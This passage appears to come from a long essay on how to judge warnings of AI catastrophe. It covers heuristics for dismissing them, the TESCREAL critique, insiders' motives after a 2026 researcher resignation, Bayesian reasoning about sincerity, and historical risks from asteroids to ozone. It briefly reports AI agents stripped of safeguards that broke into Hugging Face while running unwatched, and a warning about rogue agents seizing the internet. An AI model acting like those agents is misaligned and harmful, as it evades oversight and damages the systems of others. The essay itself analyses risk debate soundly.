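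Sceptics can fairly reply that the rock does very well. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The rock is a good starting point, but it gives the same answer for every threat, so it can't help anyone pick out the rare one that is real.

### Eight sensible rules of thumb

Nobody has time to study every warning, so people need rules for deciding which ones to ignore. Krueger's *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* collects eight such rules from the point of view of a machine-learning researcher who knows little about the arguments. He thinks the rules are generally accurate, and that at first glance they put people who worry about AI in a similar position to flat-earthers. The list predates ChatGPT, and some of the rules no longer count against AI risk.

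| Reason not to worry | Does it still apply in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders such as Musk and Hawking are worried, not experts | No, since Hinton and many others in the field are |
| Past prophets of technological doom were wrong | Yes, with the problems of counting described above |
| Nobody can explain concretely how it would happen | Partly, since some steps are now concrete and others are not |
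| The idea comes from science fiction | Yes, for people who know it only from films |
| No experiment can test it | Partly, since researchers can test some of the steps |
| Extreme predictions rarely come true | Yes |
| The AI systems I train are "dumb as doorknobs" | No |
| It is too far off to plan for | Much less than it did |

Some of the rules no longer apply because they were about the state of AI and of the profession, which have both changed. The rest still apply because they are mostly about the kind of claim being made, which progress in AI could not change.

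Several of the eight rules also overlap. "Too extreme", "too far off" and "straight out of science fiction" are largely the same reaction to the fact that the claim is about a machine nobody has built. Treating all eight rules as independent would therefore exaggerate the case against the warning: if each halved the odds, together they would cut them by a factor of 256.

A senior AI safety researcher complained that some of the rules were deliberate strawmen, since Krueger knew that experts were worried. Another reader separated two ideas in the complaint about testing. The first is that good work is hard to do without quick feedback, a difficulty that had kept this reader out of the field for years. The second is that people should believe only what experiments have confirmed, which doesn't help when they must act before the results are in. Krueger thinks researchers should not refuse to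 consider a well-made case from someone they respect, but he isn't sure that a few headlines about Musk oblige them to do anything.

### Crying wolf

Some critics discount warnings about AI because the warnings continue even though new systems keep coming out and the world doesn't end. They often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 because of its possible dangers and that now looks harmless. Others cite fears of older technologies, as the venture capitalist Sarah Guo did when she said that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

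Fears about trains and electricity are poor comparisons for warnings of AI catastrophe, because hardly anyone with relevant knowledge thought either technology would exterminate humanity. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers worried, with good reason, about electrocution from overhead wires. OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be misused, for example to mass-produce fake news. Critics also tend to cite calls for regulation as if they were failed predictions, but someone who wants safety tests for every model above a certain size hasn't predicted that the next one will cause a catastrophe.

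Some people in the movement have made specific predictions that failed, and defenders go too far if they deny this. Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology was wrong, and so was his institute's forecast that its own AI would surpass humans by 2020. Anyone who listened to Yudkowsky and his institute in 2001 has a fair complaint.

If people are still around in 2036, that will be weak evidence against someone who put extinction by then at 10%, but strong evidence against someone who put it at 99%. The first forecaster gave survival a probability of 90% and the second gave it 1%, while a sceptic who put extinction at almost nothing gave survival nearly 100%. The likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is about 1.1 against the first forecaster and about 100 against the second. People who give moderate figures will therefore be able to say for decades that nothing has refuted them, which understandably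 annoys their critics. They could make themselves easier to judge by also forecasting smaller events that should come first if they are right.

In Aesop's fable, the villagers rightly stop treating the boy's cries as evidence, but the wolf comes anyway.

### Where the idea came from

Other critics focus on where the worry came from. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create minds very different from ours. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and longtermists believe that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

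In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread in the AGI movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Globaia, in a summary of the paper for a general audience, adds that not everyone linked to these movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the movements.

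In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan thinks the label helps identify assumptions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both believe that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange and that intelligence descended from ours should spread to the stars. An outsider can easily miss these assumptions because the two men never argue about them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

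The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of this mistake and says that, by the same logic, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be one too. Statistics is a better example, because two of its founders, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, were committed eugenicists, and scientists who find eugenics repugnant still use their methods every day.

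A belief's origins matter when it has no other support. If a mapmaker copied a coastline from a novel, sailors have no reason to trust it until somebody surveys the coast. Similarly, a person who worries about AI only because everyone at their discussion group does should take the group's history seriously. But people don't need to know who first argued that a capable machine with the wrong goal would resist shutdown in order to examine the argument, and that person's views on heredity don't affect how likely the claim is to be true.

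Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about values, since a movement's history may well influence whose suffering its members notice. A commenter on *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* thought that they sometimes say false or misleading things about effective altruists, but that the moral theories have a real problem. A theory that counts the lives of vast numbers of possible future people as much as ours can seem to justify atrocities in imagined cases and, in actual ones, risks the public would find unacceptable. The commenter thought effective altruists would do better to work on that problem than to get upset about unfair media coverage.

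Brennan argues that the main disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual. People who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry more about AI, while those who don't think so worry more about climate change. The two sides are closer on what to do about AI than their language suggests. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Torres and Yudkowsky both support a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

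## Warnings from people who profit from the technology

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train large AI systems, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his critics couldn't say, as Yudkowsky's can, that he had never trained one. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). When Coxon warned in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone, many of his critics asked who would make money from the warning.

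### Six days in September

On September 8, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they had to build superintelligence first because no one else would act responsibly. He also said that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press.

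Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Some of the political activity had other causes. Newton (2026) notes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence earlier that month. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation, which became public on September 10, concerned the attack on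 Hugging Face.

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He warned that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

All this happened while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had filed confidentially in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

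### Does fear sell shares?

Serazio sums up the charge that these warnings are marketing: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". In his view, companies that want investors to pay record prices need a technology that sounds powerful enough to justify them, and talk of extinction helps whether or not anyone intends it to. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls this "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. He also complains that journalists repeat the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence.

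Some people who follow AI shares for a living agree that the warnings could help AI companies. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence says that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves (Peck, 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). In the same article, an S&P analyst said the end of civilization didn't come up in his meetings. But the investor Paul Kedrosky mentioned a fear that the talk could backfire if it led the White House to take a stake in an AI company and dilute other shareholders.

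The warnings also reach the wider public, where they seem to harm the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the laboratories as "in full panic" because the public dislikes AI and despises data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Local opposition had blocked or delayed about $130 billion of projects in the first three months of the year. A company in that position would be taking a considerable risk if it tried to impress shareholders by telling people its product might kill them.

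So it's plausible that the warnings raised Anthropic's value, but nobody has shown that they did. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that anyone issued them for that reason.

### What a motive does to the evidence

Suppose a listener gives a danger a 5% chance of being real. An insider who says what they believe would warn with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.2 if it isn't, because insiders make mistakes. An insider who wants publicity would warn with probability 0.5 either way. (These numbers are invented.) The sincere warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the listener's estimate to about 14%. The publicity-seeker's has a ratio of 1 and leaves it at 5%. A listener who thinks each kind of speaker equally likely gets

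$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.55}{0.35} \approx 1.6$$

which raises the estimate to just under 8%. Suspicion about the motive makes the warning count for less, but can't bring the estimate below 5%.

In most industries, people would suspect a company of understating the dangers of its product. Tobacco companies played down the link between smoking and cancer for decades because the truth was bad for sales, and a tobacco executive who warned customers would have been very convincing. The charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing therefore depends on AI being an exception, where danger attracts buyers. The analysts' remarks suggest that this is partly true.

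It also matters which motive the critics have in mind, since different motives would produce different warnings. Someone who wanted investment would presumably describe a danger that their own company could handle. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan doesn't fit that motive well.

Someone who wanted favourable rules would ask for rules that only large companies can meet. Readers of an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport argued about whether the companies were doing this. One thought so, and another replied that the cost of computing power already keeps newcomers out. A third answered that anyone can buy chips, but a legal department that understands AI regulation is much harder to get. This suspicion may apply to some of the companies' proposals, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models. The leading companies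 would lose most from such a ban.

A wish for attention is harder to rule out. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to *I Agree With Jacob* on the developer's blog paddo (2026). Coxon clearly wanted people to notice, but anyone who thought that everyone might die would want that too. We can therefore infer almost nothing from his planning about whether he was sincere.

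### What Coxon gave up

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a speaker's sincerity because an insincere speaker would be unlikely to do it. Anthropic's employees own none of their shares until they have stayed six months. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left after four months and therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The Daily Caller, which paddo cites, reported that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most, but he would still have left without shares. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares.

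Giving up shares in a company that might soon be worth $2 trillion is a credible signal that someone believes the danger is real. The shares are worth less to a person who thinks humanity may not survive until their retirement than to one who expects to retire on them.

Two things weaken the evidence from Coxon's resignation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if investors paid more for AI companies in general, though he accused OpenAI of recklessness in the same thread. He also became famous, and a well-known campaigner can make a living from campaigning. His resignation is therefore better evidence that he wasn't trying to raise Anthropic's share price than that he didn't want attention.

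To see how much a sacrifice can add, suppose that one sincere insider in ten would give up the shares in order to warn, but only one publicity-seeker in a hundred. The likelihood ratio of the warning becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.0325}{0.0125} = 2.6$$

and the listener's estimate rises to 12%, compared with just under 8% without the sacrifice. However much Coxon had given up, it could never exceed the 14% that a certainly sincere warning would justify. To go higher, the listener would need a reason to think that sincere insiders are good judges of the danger, and a sacrifice isn't one. Some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields in 1844 because they expected Christ to return that October. They were sincere too.

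If sincere insiders would warn just as often when there was no danger, their ratio would also be 1, and no sacrifice could make their warnings evidence of danger. This is a real possibility with AI because of who chooses to work on it. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, about a decade before he resigned. He says he finally left because the models had become so hard to monitor and because of the pressure to win. That may well be true, but a warning from someone who arrived already knowing the argument for catastrophe is weaker evidence than a warning from someone who arrived thinking it was nonsense and changed their mind because of what they saw.

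### The people who stayed

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, and presumably their shares, so they gave up much less by posting than Coxon did. The best evidence of Hubinger's sincerity is how long he has been saying the same thing. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, cites a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that a model in a position to kill us "just murders us". At the time, Anthropic had released no products and had no share sale to promote.

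Critics ask how anyone could believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and keep building it. Marks answers that companies continue because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise win. A person who thinks that AI will arrive anyway, and that their own work makes it slightly safer, can estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe and keep working on AI without contradicting themselves. But a person who stays mainly for the salary would give the same explanation, so staying is little evidence of whether someone believes their own estimate.

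Marks's remark about senior employees is weaker evidence than it sounds. Senior people see the most, but they also tend to have the most shares. And Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, so the company's most senior people would be among the most concerned even if they had learned nothing since.

Amodei has more to gain than any of them. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he calls the speed of AI development a "warning sign" and says "We need to slow down." But paddo points out that Amodei agreed with Coxon only about the danger. Coxon had raised the idea of a ban, while Amodei writes in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and would let Anthropic set its own speed while outside evaluators watch. His warning about rogue agents has the advantage of a date, March 2027, which is six months from September 2026. But he said only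 that it could happen by then, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't.

For an executive, a costly signal would be a delay that loses money. Both companies did something similar that summer when they paused some training while they investigated what their models had done. Yet on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. A pause of a few weeks is some evidence of concern, but a company that also wanted to avoid lawsuits would pause too.

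The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weaker evidence still, because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, but rarely over one it exaggerated. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on a discussion among TechCrunch editors, includes Sean O'Kane's joke that the lawyers might say the company's technology could destroy humanity, and that this would have a material adverse effect on its business. O'Kane also thought the recent incidents suggested that companies had not fully mastered their own models, and didn't look like polished publicity.

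### Sincere and possibly wrong

Two critics of the warnings accept that the insiders are sincere. One of them, Newport, complains in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the companies believe what they say and carry on regardless.

Newport thinks "AI" is much too broad a word for what worries them. An AI agent is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. OpenAI examined tens of millions of records of its coding agents and found no serious incident. By contrast, the agents behind the summer's break-ins had hacking tools, and their models had lost the safeguards that normally make them refuse. Hardly anything checked the agents' actions, and they ran for long periods, sometimes days, with no human watching.

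He proposes that companies stop building agents of this sort, and believes they would lose almost nothing by doing so. He guesses that they continue for ideological reasons. Many people in Silicon Valley expect superintelligence either to heal the world or to destroy it, and see themselves as the ones who will create it.

This is useful because it replaces a vague threat with a list of conditions that a regulator could check. The remedy is less convincing. The companies removed the safeguards to test what the models could do, and ending the tests would leave the models just as capable. Someone else could then supply the tools and remove the safeguards. Newport also doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent, and his estimate of the danger depends far more on that doubt than on what Amodei believes about the future. We can't predict what a technology will do from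 the ideology that may have led people to build it.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, is more sympathetic. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he writes that Coxon acted "genuinely and with good intentions" and that attempts to discredit him through his personal life were no use. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's successes in mathematics had made people more receptive by September, and fear then spread because it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it.

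He thinks the insiders are sincere but "out of touch". His friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic often say people there work with a "religious energy", and he believes anyone who spends their days in such a place will develop a distorted view of progress. This would lower the value of a sincere warning in the example above. It also means Coxon, Hubinger and Marks don't count as three independent witnesses, because they worked in the same company and heard the same conversations.

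Lambert also gives technical reasons. The insiders' case depends on AI systems improving their successors faster and faster. He expects "lossy self-improvement" instead, in which AI speeds up some research but people still have to make decisions and allocate computing power, and the models remain weak in areas such as intuition and creativity. He concedes that many insiders bet on AI early and have repeatedly forecast its abilities better than he has. He is right that this doesn't make their next forecast correct, but their record is better than their critics' and concerns the very question he disputes. That record is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill anyone. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and gives no number.

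### Ignorance and interest

For years, when people outside the AI laboratories warned about the technology, critics replied that they didn't understand it. Now people inside the laboratories are giving similar warnings, and critics reply that they profit from it. Both objections can be fair, but together they exclude almost everyone, because the companies pay the people who know most about unreleased models.

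A speaker who passed both tests would have seen the strongest systems up close, own no shares in any AI company, and keep their job however they judged the danger. Some people come close, such as Christiano, who became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation after leaving OpenAI. According to Constantin, Christiano wrote after Coxon's resignation that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. But he had already worried about AI for many years, so he had not changed sides.

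People who resign often pass the first test but only part of the second. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left that autumn. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Former employees may still own shares in the company they left.

People who deny the danger have to pass the same tests. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and the Pentagon official who spoke of a "doom loop" works for a department that wants to use AI. Their denials deserve as much skepticism as Amodei's warnings, though they are no reason to believe in the danger.

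Some evidence depends much less on anyone's motives. Hugging Face was the victim of the break-in and had no obvious reason to advertise the skill of OpenAI's models. Its account agrees with that of OpenAI, the company at fault, so a listener can believe it without trusting either company very much. One break-in isn't enough to estimate the probability of extinction, but the account of it is a firmer starting point than a stranger's estimate of 10%.

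### A hundred million views

The resignations of Leike from OpenAI in 2024, Coxon from Anthropic, and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 reached audiences of very different sizes. When he left, Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports in Fortune that Coxon's resignation drew over 100 million views, Leike's 6.1 million and Sharma's roughly 1 million in 48 hours. Fortune journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article, so its figures are worth comparing with others.

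Coxon's figure holds up. Axios counted over 115 million views by September 9, Forlini (2026) over 150 million on September 10, Newton 159 million at about the same time, and paddo 169 million on September 13. These are views, not people, although Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people. The counts are also for the first post in the thread. The later post, which claimed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had 24.1 million views, about a sixth as many, on X's own counter, which is visible in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse? Here Are 9 AI Experts* (2026).

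The anonymous My Privacy Blog reported over a million views in 48 hours for Sharma, months before Fortune's article. Leike's figure of 6 million has the weakest support. The blog paddo gives the same number, but it published three days after Fortune and may have copied it. An error in Leike's figure would hardly matter, because Coxon's audience would still be many times larger even if the true number were twice as high.

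The three claims were less alike than such comparisons suggest. Leike had complained about OpenAI's priorities. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Sharma's two-page, footnoted letter was about "interconnected crises" beyond AI, and that he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Only Coxon wrote that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone within a few years. His message was plainer and more frightening, so it would have spread further at any time. His colleagues' public agreement, the break-ins and the anger about data centres must have helped it spread too.

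The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and therefore repeat it, so others hear it more often. Lichtenberg points out that this can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one. A huge audience is therefore no reason to believe Coxon over people who said less dramatic things to fewer readers.

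Many sensible people can agree on a claim with very little evidence behind it. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether a claim is true, and each hint is right two times out of three. People announce their opinions in turn, and everyone hears the earlier ones. If the first two both say "true", the odds are 4 to 1 in favour. A third person whose hint points to "false" should halve those odds to 2 to 1, and so still says "true". So does everyone afterwards, whatever their hint. Even if a million people agree, their agreement reflects only the first two hints, and there is still a 20% chance that they are all wrong. Economists call this an information cascade.

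Something different may have happened among the laboratories' own staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a "preference cascade", in which people who already hold an opinion in private begin to say it openly once others do. Such a cascade gives outsiders new information about what the staff believe. There are signs that the staff were already worried before they spoke openly. Axios journalists had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months before publishing *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, and found them "increasingly spooked".

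More than 1,300 employees had publicly signed the July letter about tools for slowing AI development by the time Coxon resigned, according to Nolan, and Lichtenberg notes that co-founders of Anthropic were among them. After Coxon's thread, two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that they too thought the laboratories should slow down, paddo reports. Calls to slow down make a poor sales pitch because a company that does so risks losing customers to its rivals, though such calls can still add to the company's reputation for owning something powerful. They also give outsiders little evidence about the risk of extinction, since someone can want a slower pace because of much smaller dangers.

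## How other strange-sounding risks were received

People warned of strange-sounding dangers long before AI companies existed, and we now know how accurate several of those warnings were. Seven of these dangers, from asteroid impacts to the year 2000 computer bug, are useful to compare with AI. For each, we can ask who raised the danger, what seemed odd about it, what people could check at the time, what changed their minds, and what eventually happened.

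### Asteroids and the giggle factor

In 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about what an asteroid a few miles wide would do if it hit the Earth. Several eminent scientists made similar remarks over the next three decades, and hardly anyone followed them up. Chapman (1998), a planetary scientist who spent years trying to get his colleagues to discuss the danger, tells the story in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*.

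The best evidence came from people working on a different problem. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay at Gubbio in Italy contained far more iridium than normal, a metal rare in the Earth's crust and common in meteorites. The layer dated from 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, and the team concluded that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed them. Doubters replied that volcanoes could have produced the iridium and the shocked quartz in deposits of the same age. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Asteroid Watch*, a team at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory then shocked some quartz and found that volcanoes are too weak to shock it. In 1991 geologists recognized a huge buried crater in Yucatán as the impact site.

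The idea that asteroid impacts could endanger people now alive still struck many scientists as faintly ridiculous. In 1988 Chapman and his colleague David Morrison submitted a paper on the danger to a conference about mass extinctions. The organizers first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion, but then let the two men put up a poster. The journal *Science* later rejected one of their articles without sending it to reviewers. Astronomers called this kind of reaction "the giggle factor", and they were still complaining about it in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. It didn't help that one of the first politicians to express concern was Vice President Dan Quayle, whom comedians already mocked.

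Critics also asked who would profit. At a workshop in Los Alamos in 1992, Edward Teller and other weapons scientists discussed destroying asteroids with technology from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for shooting down Soviet missiles. The organizers kept reporters out, which made them more suspicious. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Other critics suspected astronomers of wanting money for telescopes. Chapman, who was at the workshop, thought many of the weapons scientists were relying on a flawed analysis that made small asteroids look dangerous, when they actually burn up in the atmosphere. The weapons scientists had the most obvious motive and were wrong about small asteroids, but the danger from large ones was real.

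In July 1994 the pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Astronomers learned little from the crash about how often such objects hit the Earth, and their estimates had already been solid for several years. But Congress asked NASA for a plan to find dangerous asteroids before the last piece had landed. NASA delivered one a year later and recommended against paying for it. It did not promise to roughly double its spending on the search until 1998. That March, astronomers had announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and had withdrawn the claim a day later. Two films about impacts came out the same summer. The false alarm and the films seem to have helped the search more than a decade of sound evidence had.

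By August 2025, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 asteroids more than a kilometre wide and thought about 50 were still missing. None of the known ones is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Chapman put the chance of an impact by an object of that size at about 1 in 1,000 per century. If the missing asteroids are as dangerous as the others seemed before anyone had tracked them, the remaining risk per century is about

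$$\frac{50}{924} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{18{,}500}$$

Comets add some risk, because astronomers usually find them much later than asteroids. The search for smaller asteroids is less complete. The Washington Times (2026) reports that NASA has located only about 40% of those more than 140 metres wide, any of which could destroy a city. The warnings about asteroids were right that the danger exists, although no disaster has followed.

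### Spray cans and the end of the world

One night in the autumn of 1973, the chemist Sherwood Rowland came home from his laboratory in Irvine, California, and his wife asked how the work was going. He said it was going very well, but "it just means, I think, the end of the world," according to *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times profile of him.

Rowland and a younger colleague, Mario Molina, had been asking what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. Measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock suggested that nearly all the CFCs ever made were still in the air. Rowland and Molina worked out that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy up to 100,000 molecules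 of ozone, the gas that protects life on the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. At first they thought they must have made a huge error.

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then used in aerosol sprays such as deodorant, could damage the ozone layer. The idea sounded odd, and neither man had a background in atmospheric chemistry. The Academy of Achievement quotes an industrialist who called the theory "a science fiction tale", and in 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. Senator Dale Bumpers, who held hearings on the subject, recalled that the industry tried to make Rowland look like an oddball. Rowland was a conventional and successful chemist who had founded his university's chemistry department. People thought him odd because he had given a strange warning and kept repeating it. Organizers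 of scientific meetings withdrew invitations, and government and industry panels mostly left him out for about a decade.

Committees of the National Academy of Sciences began examining the theory within months, and they supported it. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, though nobody had yet measured a serious loss of ozone. Other propellants were available, so the ban was an easy first step.

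In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley had fallen sharply each spring since the late 1970s. Most scientists had expected the clearest losses high above the tropics, and the Survey had considered ending the measurements at Halley to save money. A year later, NASA scientists confirmed from satellite data that the ozone hole covered the whole continent. Rowland and Molina had been right about the cause, but their theory had not predicted that the damage would be worst over Antarctica.

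In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the use of CFCs by half, and they later tightened the treaty to a complete phase-out. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. Such estimates involve a lot of guesswork, especially as governments had signed a framework agreement two months before the discovery appeared in print. But people certainly find it easier to worry about an observed hole in the ozone layer than about calculations that predict ozone loss.

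The ozone layer is now recovering slowly and unevenly. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, though ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the long-term recovery remains on track. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that new emissions could delay the recovery by up to ten years.

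### COVID-19 before the emergency

On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat that seven people from a local market had an illness like SARS. Four days later the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. On the night of Li's message, ProMED, a mailing list that tracks outbreaks, carried a request for information about pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

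In the United States, many of the people who worried early about Covid-19 were programmers and investors with no medical training. In February 2020 the news site Recode reported that technology companies, including Marc Andreessen's investment firm, were asking visitors not to shake hands. Many readers saw this as rich people panicking over something less dangerous than flu. At the end of the month the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke*, which compared people waiting for permission to worry with the students in Latané and Darley's smoky-room experiment.

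Anyone could check the most important part of the warning with simple arithmetic. If cases double every five days, they grow 64-fold in a month, so a small number of cases was little comfort. China had also closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, which governments don't do for ordinary flu. But most people weren't persuaded until they saw overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy in March. The World Health Organization later estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years.

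The outsiders deserve some credit, though less than their admirers give them. Some official advice was bad: in mid-January the WHO passed on a Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people, and at the end of February the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks. But the WHO also declared an international emergency on January 30, four weeks before Falkovich's essay. Good forecasters outside official bodies also underestimated the spread. On February 20, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. Some outsiders confidently played down the threat. Musk called the panic "dumb" in early March and predicted close to zero new American cases by the end of April, when there were more than 20,000 a day.

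### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Teller had raised a stranger risk fifty years before he took up asteroids. In the summer of 1942, while working on the theory of the atomic bomb with Oppenheimer's group in Berkeley, he wondered whether the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

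Very few people knew about the problem, and several of them could work on it directly. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out a fuller version of the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report of August 1946, when the United States had already exploded several atomic bombs. They made assumptions that favoured a self-sustaining reaction and still found that it would die out. But they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

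The physicists seem to have been fairly sure before the first test, in July 1945, that the bomb would not cause a global catastrophe, since Fermi annoyed his superiors by offering bets on whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Compton had been prepared to stop the project if the chance of catastrophe was greater than about three in a million. If Buck was right, this was one of the first p(doom) thresholds, but Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability.

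Countries have since exploded more than 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the largest of them about 2,000 times as powerful as the first.

### Black holes near Geneva

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, critics warned that it might create a tiny black hole that would sink into the Earth and consume it. Two of them sued in Hawaii to stop the experiment.

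The fear was better founded than it seemed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that physicists who had written about such black holes assumed they would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But some physicists had also suggested using the collider to test whether Hawking radiation exists. Critics reasonably asked whether it was safe to rely on an effect that the collider might be used to test.

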